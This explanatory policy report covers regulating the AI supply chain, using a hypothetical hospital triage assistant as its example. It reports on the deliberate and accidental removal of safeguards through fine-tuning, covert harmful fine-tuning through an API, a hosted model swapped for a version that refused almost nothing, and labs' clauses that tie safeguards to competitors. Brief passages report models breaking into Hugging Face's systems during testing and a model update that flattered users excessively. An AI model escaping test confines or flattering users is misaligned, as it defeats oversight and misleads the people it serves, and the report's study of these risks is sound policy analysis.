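# Regulating the whole AI supply chain so that no single company can undo safety rules

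## The companies and users along the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations and people that supply, build, adapt, distribute, deploy and use AI. Few AI products come from a single company. One firm makes the chips, another rents out the computers, another trains a model, and others adapt, run and resell it, often without dealing with firms earlier in the chain. A government that wants these products to be safe has to decide which companies and users to regulate, and a rule that binds only one of them may achieve little if another can undo its effect.

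This section uses the example of a triage assistant for a hospital emergency department, software that reads the notes a nurse takes when a patient arrives and suggests how soon a doctor should see that patient. The product is hypothetical, but companies of every kind along its chain exist. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something on which the other's AI work materially depends; the recipient is downstream. These terms are relative, so a cloud company is downstream of the firm that made its chips and upstream of the firm that trains a model on them. Google or Amazon can occupy several positions at once. The chain can also loop, since records of how people use a product can go into training the next model.

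### From the chip to the patient

Firms such as NVIDIA, which designs AI processors, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips, are far upstream. A chip maker knows its direct buyers and decides what to sell them, but it does not normally learn which models its chips train, or that one of those models will help to sort patients. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing, storage and networking. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that nearly all AI deployments depend on these providers. A cloud provider knows who holds an account and how much computing the account uses, and it can close the account, but it is harder for the provider to tell what the computing is for.

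The upstream developer trains the general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Older medical AI models, such as those that predict sepsis, learn one task from examples with known answers, and their developers often work closely with the customer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model instead learns by filling in missing words across very large amounts of text. The resulting internal representation can be used for tasks the model was not trained to do. This generality also distances the developer from how the model is used. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not what customers will do with them, while the organisation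 that uses the product knows its own use well but may know nothing of the limitations.

Upstream developers also add the first safeguards, meaning measures that keep a model from causing harm. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit who has access, and monitor use. These choices carry over into other companies' products, where they are not always helpful. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a shop whose customer-service chatbot refuses to answer reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model's developer considers those topics unacceptable.

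How much control the upstream developer keeps depends on how it releases the model. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the developer offers access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on machines it owns or manages, and customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes the usual terms as payment per request, a standard contract for smaller customers, few if any checks on customers' identities or intentions, and a right for the supplier to change or withdraw the service at will. If the developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines or recall the copies.

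A downstream developer, here a small medical-software company, builds the triage assistant by fine-tuning the general-purpose model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as several years of triage notes and the doctors' eventual findings. Fine-tuning requires no knowledge of how the upstream developer built the model, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the upstream developer need not know how or why anyone might do it. Some upstream developers offer fine-tuning as a service and keep the modified model on their own machines. The software company knows what the product is for and which notes it used, but it typically has little information about the original training and testing. Such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than upstream developers, according to Reed and colleagues, yet they adapt the model for the setting where harm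 occurs. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a guide for British policymakers, Brown (2023) warns that some small businesses selling directly to customers will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

The model host then runs the modified model. The host may be the upstream developer, the software company or a cloud provider, and the choice affects who can monitor the model in use. On Bedrock, the AWS service for running other companies' models, AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot see the logs or what customers type and receive, according to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation. For certain models, however, the customer must accept a mode in which AWS may retain usage data and share them with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Under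 another setting, AWS stores no requests or answers and shares none. A hospital has good reason to prefer this setting because it keeps patients' details from other companies, but it also deprives the upstream developer of the evidence it would need to notice that its model was giving dangerous advice.

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to the public. It knows its patients, staff and routines. It can decide who may use the assistant and whether a nurse must confirm each suggestion, and it can stop using the product. It usually cannot inspect the model, and it may not know how many companies contributed to it. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the supply chain can add a system prompt, a standing text sent to the model with the user's question, but can read only its own. The hospital might thus tell the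 model to be cautious without knowing that the software company has told it to be brief.

The nurse, as the user, sees the notes that go in and the suggestion that comes out, and can overrule the suggestion. The patient sees even less. Reed and colleagues use a separate term, "recipient", for people who bear the consequences of an AI system's action but had no part in producing it.

### The accountability horizon

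Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". An organisation can generally identify those it deals with directly, and perhaps those they deal with in turn. Beyond these two steps, it may be unable to find out who is involved or where data go. Even when it can identify a company, it may not know what that company does. The medical-software company, for example, knows whose model it fine-tuned but cannot say what was in the training data.

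*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain as a graph. Each component is a point, and arrows lead to it from the components that feed directly into it. A component's maker typically knows these "parents" and sometimes the "grandparents", but not the whole graph, so it can miss connections among its own suppliers. Suppose the general-purpose model and the software company's triage notes both draw on the same collection of patient records. The finished assistant may then be overconfident about patients who resemble those in the collection, and the company has no reason to test for this if it doesn't know about the overlap.

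Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which such a fault affects hospitals. One company's voice-to-text model transcribes doctors' remarks into electronic patient records. Another company's model uses the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The voice-to-text company releases an update that works better overall but mistranscribes a small number of medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis estimates become inaccurate in some hospitals, doctors respond more slowly to patients in danger, and several hospitals let their contracts for the sepsis model lapse. The voice-to-text company may never learn of this, and the sepsis company may not know that the voice-to-text company exists. A hospital that switches to a rival sepsis model may be no better off, because the new model would use the same faulty records.

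Reed and colleagues give three reasons why companies and users further down the chain don't learn about a risk. Suppliers may keep it to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, or they may not know that they have created it. The risk may also arise only when several companies' components work together, so that it doesn't show until the finished product is in use, as in the sepsis case. AI agents, which are systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, add a further difficulty. They can use other AI systems and tools while they work, so the deployer may not have a list of suppliers in advance.

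Ordinary software also depends on other people's components, and Brown cites an analysis that found more than 130 outside libraries used by a single machine-learning framework. AI differs, according to Brown, because its models are so new and complex, and change so fast, that it is hard to specify precisely what they do.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that assessing a risk takes knowledge of both how a model was developed and where it is used, and that in many cases no organisation has enough of both. They therefore doubt that laws based on risk management suit these chains at all. That probably goes too far. They reason from how cloud services work and do not measure how much companies can find out, and contracts partly determine how far along the chain a company can see. On Bedrock, for example, some developers see customers' data because customers must agree to share it before using those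 developers' models. Market structure also matters. In the sepsis example, a single company that owned the records system and both models could trace the fault internally and test each update before release, though Hopkins and colleagues expect that it would have little incentive to admit the fault to anyone outside.

### A map of the chain

Until recently there was little systematic evidence about who supplies whom. To collect it, Cen and colleagues started from 36 companies and institutes that they chose as major model developers. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from the news articles, press releases and company blogs they found. The search yielded over 13,000 documents and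 about 9,700 actors, of which 4,520 remained after the researchers dropped those that appeared only once or twice. They checked 50 relationships by hand against the sources and found that 45 were right in every respect and one had the wrong status. They could not check the sources for the other four.

The researchers measured concentration by how unevenly established ties were spread among companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and 1 if one company has them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares of ties. Its inverse is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same index, so a low inverse means high concentration.

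| Part of the network | Companies | Gini coefficient | Ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Cen and colleagues find that computing and hardware are the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain, with models close behind. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% have trended upward, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which suggests that concentration is falling.

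The researchers then looked for chokepoints, places where a few companies supply something that many others need. They used an algorithm to sort the network into clusters of organisations with many neighbours in common, then counted how many neighbours each organisation had outside its own cluster. Google had 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA had 165 and the runner-up, AMD, had 48. Among models, OpenAI had a much narrower lead, with 213 to Google's 177 and Anthropic's 168. A separate ranking by direction of supply put TSMC furthest upstream, and government bodies and corporate buyers such as Uber furthest downstream.

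These figures need to be read with caution. They count reported relationships without weighting them by the money involved or by how easily a customer could switch suppliers. TSMC has only 27 neighbours outside its computing and hardware cluster, although it makes the chips that NVIDIA and AMD design; a supplier with few customers can still be indispensable. The larger problem is the starting list, which Cen and colleagues acknowledge tilts the map towards large model developers. All fifteen of the best-connected organisations are on that list. NVIDIA is on it and AMD is not, which must account for some of the gap between them. The map also omits private contracts. It therefore has the most detail around the big developers and the least at the downstream end, where the medical-software company and the hospital would be.

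Each of these parties controls part of the triage assistant, so the effect of a rule on any one of them depends on what the others do. Suppose a law requires the upstream developer to train its model to urge a doctor's review whenever symptoms suggest sepsis. The software company can weaken that behaviour through fine-tuning, perhaps unintentionally, and the host may run the altered model without knowing it has changed. The hospital can set up its screens so that nurses see only a score. If the law applies to the hospital instead, the hospital must vouch for a model that it cannot inspect and that a supplier may soon update.

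## How changes made downstream can undo a developer's safeguards

A downstream developer may remove a model's safeguards on purpose, or lose them by accident while training the model for an ordinary task. It may also leave the safeguards intact but make the model more capable than the version the upstream developer tested. These cases need different rules. Advice to test the model again might be enough for the medical-software company in the triage example, but it would not stop someone who wants a model that never refuses.

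### Deliberate removal

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models with intentionally removed safeguards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These were posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. The report also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Removing safeguards used to take some knowledge of how models work internally. After a tool automated the process in late 2025, the number of new models without safeguards rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

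Other counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examines the use of such models in cybercrime, counts 11,598 out of more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, averaging 15,461 downloads each. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of them under its content policy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on their tags. The totals depend on the search terms and on whether compressed copies are included. 10a Labs also used a language model to classify what it found and did not check the results against human judgement. The counts show that removal is routine, but they are too rough to measure a trend across studies.

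Many people who want models without safeguards may have acceptable reasons. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such a model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

Modifying a model can remove its safeguards while leaving most of its abilities intact. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested this on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against modification. They applied nine kinds of modification to each model, tried 40 settings for each kind, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and convincingly helpful). They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.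 Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with, such as one from the French company Mistral that scored 0.64 before modification. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on two larger ones gave similar results.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that removing a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the developer has trained the model to withstand thousands of rounds of further training.

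A deployer may not notice the change. In November 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models, disclosed that an intruder had replaced a DeepSeek model on its service with a copy that refused almost nothing. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Intellect later ran the copy on two capability tests and found the scores unchanged. A hospital that checked only whether its assistant still gave accurate answers would have missed such a swap.

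### Accidental loss

Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened them. Harmless examples pass a company's screening for toxic content, so this loss is harder to prevent than an openly malicious change.

The closest evidence to the triage example comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which covers several families of models that developers had fine-tuned for medicine. Safety fell in three families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) and rose consistently in UltraMedical. In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. The researchers suggest that training a model to answer clinical questions rewards it for following instructions, which may make it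 less likely to refuse. The UltraMedical result indicates that a careful developer can avoid the loss of safety.

Laboratory studies have found larger effects. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers had selected those recordings from larger collections, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary company should expect. Hossain and colleagues found that one of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.35 on their scale after harmless fine-tuning, against 0.85 after malicious changes. The same caution applies here because both averages use the most harmful of the 40 settings.

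Fine-tuning is very common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models given longer additional training. About 7% of downloads were of models modified at least twice. Much less is known about how often the resulting products have lost safeguards, because a company that doesn't test for the loss has nothing to report. The experiments also mostly measure whether a model answers requests it should refuse, so they reveal less about subtler behaviour, such as how readily the triage assistant urges a doctor's review.

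### Added capability

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) draws on a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues of how much a model can improve after its initial training. Davidson and colleagues expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to get the same result. If a change makes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5. Most of the enhancements they studied gave a gain above 5, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

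The estimate is now dated, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. But the general finding has held up. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power when it answers. Upstream developers use these techniques themselves, which may leave less for others to add cheaply. But downstream developers can still combine them in ways that nobody upstream has tried.

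Upstream developers and regulators use tests of the original model to decide which safeguards it needs. If the model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill in, say, biology, a later enhancement could take it past that level without any new test. Casper and colleagues describe such hidden capabilities in open-weight models as poorly understood.

An upstream developer can test how far downstream changes could undo its safeguards by attempting the worst modifications itself. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for dangerous uses and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose making these tests standard.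 They would judge an open-weight model by the greatest capability a well-resourced group could draw out of it, and would therefore treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a model behind an API. Their proposal has some credibility with industry because Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, helped write it.

### Why the release method matters

A developer that offers a model only through an API can correct its mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. After outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

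A site such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But determined users can find another copy. 10a Labs found that each model without safeguards had on average 2.4 compressed copies, often under other accounts or on other sites. One account that had posted 936 of them later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of those models remained in circulation. Similarly, an upstream developer can publish a safer version of a model but cannot make anyone install it.

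API access gives the upstream developer only limited control over its model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API so that it would follow harmful instructions. The developer also needs to see API traffic to know how its model is being used, and on Amazon's Bedrock it usually can't. Closed weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a theft would be as irreversible as an open release, and the stolen model could be more capable than those released openly.

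There are still good reasons to release weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patients' records there, and outside researchers can examine the model for faults. Because publishing weights is irreversible, developers can delay it. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay gives a developer time to find problems before release, but it doesn't help with problems that appear afterwards.

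### What tamper-resistant models achieve

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive modification, but these have often done worse in later tests than in the original papers. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these safeguards report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best hold for several hundred training steps (each step is one adjustment of the model's weights). *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how slight changes to the test, such as a different random starting point, overturned the original conclusions about two safeguards.

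Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They also tested a version of one defence that its inventors had published. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 but also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18, so few companies would want to build on the protected model.

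The defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the training to 64 steps and the harmful share of the data to 2%, one carefully adjusted defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, though other models improved less. This suggests that such defences may be more useful for protecting careless companies from accidents than for stopping people who want to remove the safeguards.

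A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added later. Casper and colleagues report that one such filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. The method seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It failed in one test on gpt-oss, and it does little to make general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, harder to remove. A user can also give the model a textbook or scientific paper that contains the missing knowledge.

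Filtering would therefore do little for the triage assistant, because the safeguard there is a tendency to recommend caution, which a developer cannot create by leaving facts out. For now, the only way to know whether that tendency remains after fine-tuning is to test the finished product.

### Three responses

Williams and colleagues consider three ways for governments to respond, which they think would work best in combination.

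A government could regulate downstream developers directly. The regulator could then act against the company that made a dangerous change, and well-meaning companies would know what they had to do. Even a simple registration requirement would help regulators learn who modifies models and how. There is a precedent in aviation, where a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft in the United States or the EU must get a supplemental certificate, which requires showing how the change affects the whole aircraft.

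Regulating downstream developers directly is difficult because there are so many of them. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Regulation could drive out smaller companies, and others might ignore it if they expected no enforcement. Some could not comply because they cannot see enough of the original model to find the risks. Direct duties would also do little about people who anonymously post models with the safeguards removed.

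Alternatively, a government could hold upstream developers responsible for foreseeable downstream changes. Developers might have to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, leave a margin of safety, restrict and monitor fine-tuning, and tell customers which changes are dangerous. This would concentrate the work in a few well-resourced companies, many of which say they already do some of it. But the regulator might then have no power over the company that made the change. An upstream developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that the developer was legally barred from doing. Strict duties could also lead developers to ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods.

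The approach suits models offered through an API better than open-weight models, because most of these controls stop working once the weights are public. For an open-weight model, the duty would mostly apply before release, when the developer can still test modified versions, filter the training data or decide not to publish.

The least intrusive choice is to rely on guidance and existing law. Guidance needs no new legislation and lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory. Negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, and it can cover dangers that regulators did not foresee. But it applies only after someone is harmed, and the injured person may struggle to prove which company's carelessness caused the harm. Small companies may also never read the guidance, and malicious ones will ignore it.

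Williams and colleagues recommend that governments at least issue guidance, and that they place duties on upstream developers wherever they regulate those developers. They also recommend monitoring harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate downstream developers. This order makes sense when a company weakens safeguards by accident, because it usually wants its product to work safely and needs information and tests. It is less convincing when someone deliberately removes safeguards from an open-weight model, because upstream duties cannot affect copies already in circulation.

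### Which downstream developers to cover

If governments do regulate downstream developers, Williams and colleagues would impose duties only on those whose changes could create an unacceptable risk. They propose a three-step test, which two hypothetical companies can illustrate.

The first is a security company that trains a highly capable open-weight model to stop refusing requests for attack code, so that its staff can test clients' networks. The regulator begins by checking whether the original model is itself regulated, which it is. It then checks whether the company has intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way. The company has, so the test covers it even though its purpose is legitimate. The company must register with the authority and describe the original model, the changes and the intended use. It must also show either that the changes do not raise the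 risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the risk, for example by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

The medical-software company builds its triage assistant on the same model, so it also meets the first condition. It has not knowingly altered any safeguards, so the regulator's last step is to ask whether the company has any other reason to believe its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the upstream developer, a marked improvement on tasks in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of computing power, which the EU also uses to judge modifications. Training on a few years of triage notes would probably involve none of these. The company falls outside the test and owes no special duties.

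That outcome keeps the burden on small companies low, but it depends on what the company knows. If fine-tuning accidentally removes some of the model's safeguards, a company that tests for the loss and finds it may come under the regulation, while one that never tests stays outside. The rule could therefore discourage companies from running the tests that would reveal an accident. Requiring every company that modifies a regulated model to rerun a standard set of safety tests would reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues come close to this when they suggest, as voluntary guidance, that upstream developers supply such tests. The health-attendant study goes further and calls for safety evaluation to be a mandatory part of developing medical language models.

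Another gap is that the test excludes any model that was unregulated to begin with. Williams and colleagues chose this deliberately, to keep the regulation from spreading, though they acknowledge that someone could enhance a less advanced model until it posed an unacceptable risk. The gap could be considerable. 10a Labs found that 41% of the entries in its collection had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and many models of that size would probably fall outside a law aimed at the most capable ones.

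### Whether documented harms are still scarce

In August 2025, Williams and colleagues acknowledged that verifiable examples of harm by downstream developers were "surprisingly scarce". They thought this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and because journalists rarely report whether a model had been modified. They knew of harmful deepfakes but could not tell whether modified models had produced them.

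For sexual images of children, the admission no longer holds. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. Some of their evidence dates from 2024, so the admission was arguably too broad when Williams and colleagues made it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, has since recorded a steep rise. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse in 2025, and that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real victims. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 videos for 2025, up from 13 the year before, and notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year. These totals depend partly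 on where analysts look and what the public reports, and they do not separate material made with modified models from the rest.

The evidence for language models is weaker. The counts from Hugging Face and GitHub show that models without safeguards are easy to get and that some people build malicious tools with them, but they do not link a particular model to a particular victim. The case for broadly regulating everyone who adapts a language model is still unproven by the standard Williams and colleagues set, which is harm that persists despite guidance and upstream duties.

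A narrow rule against models made for child abuse imagery is easier to justify. In *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse*, the IWF calls on the EU to ban models fine-tuned for this purpose, and Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would create a similar offence. Such a law can apply directly to whoever makes or shares the modified model. It requires no estimate of computing power or judgement about acceptable risk, because the model has no legitimate use to protect.

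## How one developer's weak standards can lower everyone else's

A company that strips the safeguards from a model affects only that model and the products that use it. A frontier developer, one whose models are among the most capable, can have a wider effect by releasing a model with weak safeguards. In their safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks they test for and which safeguards they will apply, several of its rivals have reserved the right to relax their own safeguards in response. If they did, downstream developers that build on their models would inherit weaker safeguards even though nobody had modified those models.

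### Marginal risk and its baselines

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, which is the total. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence about their absolute probability, but testers can compare how far people get in a dangerous task with and without a model.

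One developer's weak standards can lower everyone else's if developers judge a model's risk by comparing it with what competitors currently offer, because each dangerous release then makes the next one look safer. A developer can instead compare its model with human experts, with its own previous model, or with the tools available at a fixed date. Rivals' new releases don't affect a comparison with a fixed date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, uses this kind of baseline in one threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021.

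Other industries use marginal risk too, but rarely in this way. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Their nearest parallel is virus research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, and frontier developers do not.

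### What the clauses allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, added a clause, absent from the 2023 version, that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to another developer's weaker ones. The clause applies if another frontier developer produces a system with high or critical capability in an area OpenAI tracks, such as cybersecurity, without comparable safeguards. Before lowering the safeguards it requires in that area, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly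 acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI added the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could meet the condition with very few, and only its own judgement about overall risk would keep its safeguards stronger than that. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not apply the clause's conditions to that step.

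The clause drew criticism from the start (Fortune, 2025), and it has remained in place since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. After that incident, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but did not mention competitors' safeguards (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In September it was still using the framework to classify its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

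Google DeepMind has changed how far its safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Its first framework, from May 2024, did not refer to competitors' safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that let it adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), raises the security standard for misuse risks, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, indicates that Google DeepMind still expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the industry adopts them broadly.

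In February 2025, Meta went further and made the comparison part of its critical threshold. A model reached the threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If this test is taken literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither model would reach the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon used vaguer tests of how much a model adds to existing tools, which for Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models.

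### How Anthropic changed its starting point

Under Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause, which it kept in its May 2025 version. The clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

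Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ little for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science background make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its existing protections for these models and expects to meet the industry standard. The plans and recommendations differ much more for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep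 central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports on the risks.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and adds safeguards if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but it dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable.

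This change matters most when nobody knows how good rivals' safeguards are. Under the old policy, Anthropic's requirements stayed high in that case, because the company needed grounds for lowering them. Under the new policy, the requirements stay at the level of the company's own plan, because Anthropic must do more only if it has good evidence about its competitors. An appendix to the policy lists the situations in which it must do more.

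| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and delay as needed until it can |
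| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it passes Anthropic's threshold for automating research. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to judge whether a situation applies without enough information to be sure. It also remains free to pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

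Anthropic's commitments to delay do not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no significant lead and cannot show that every competitor has strong measures. One careless company therefore releases Anthropic from its promise to wait until its own measures match those of the careful companies. The 2024 clause dealt with the same situation in a different way.

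If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its own policy requires it to report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These checks are useful, but as Williams and Freund observe, they rely largely on the company's account of itself. The policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances or when the trust requests one.

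### The argument for matching rivals

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by pointing to a collective action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Safeguards take money and time. OpenAI, for instance, estimates that its new monitoring of models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. A developer bears the full burden of its own safeguards, but the danger to society depends on every developer's models.

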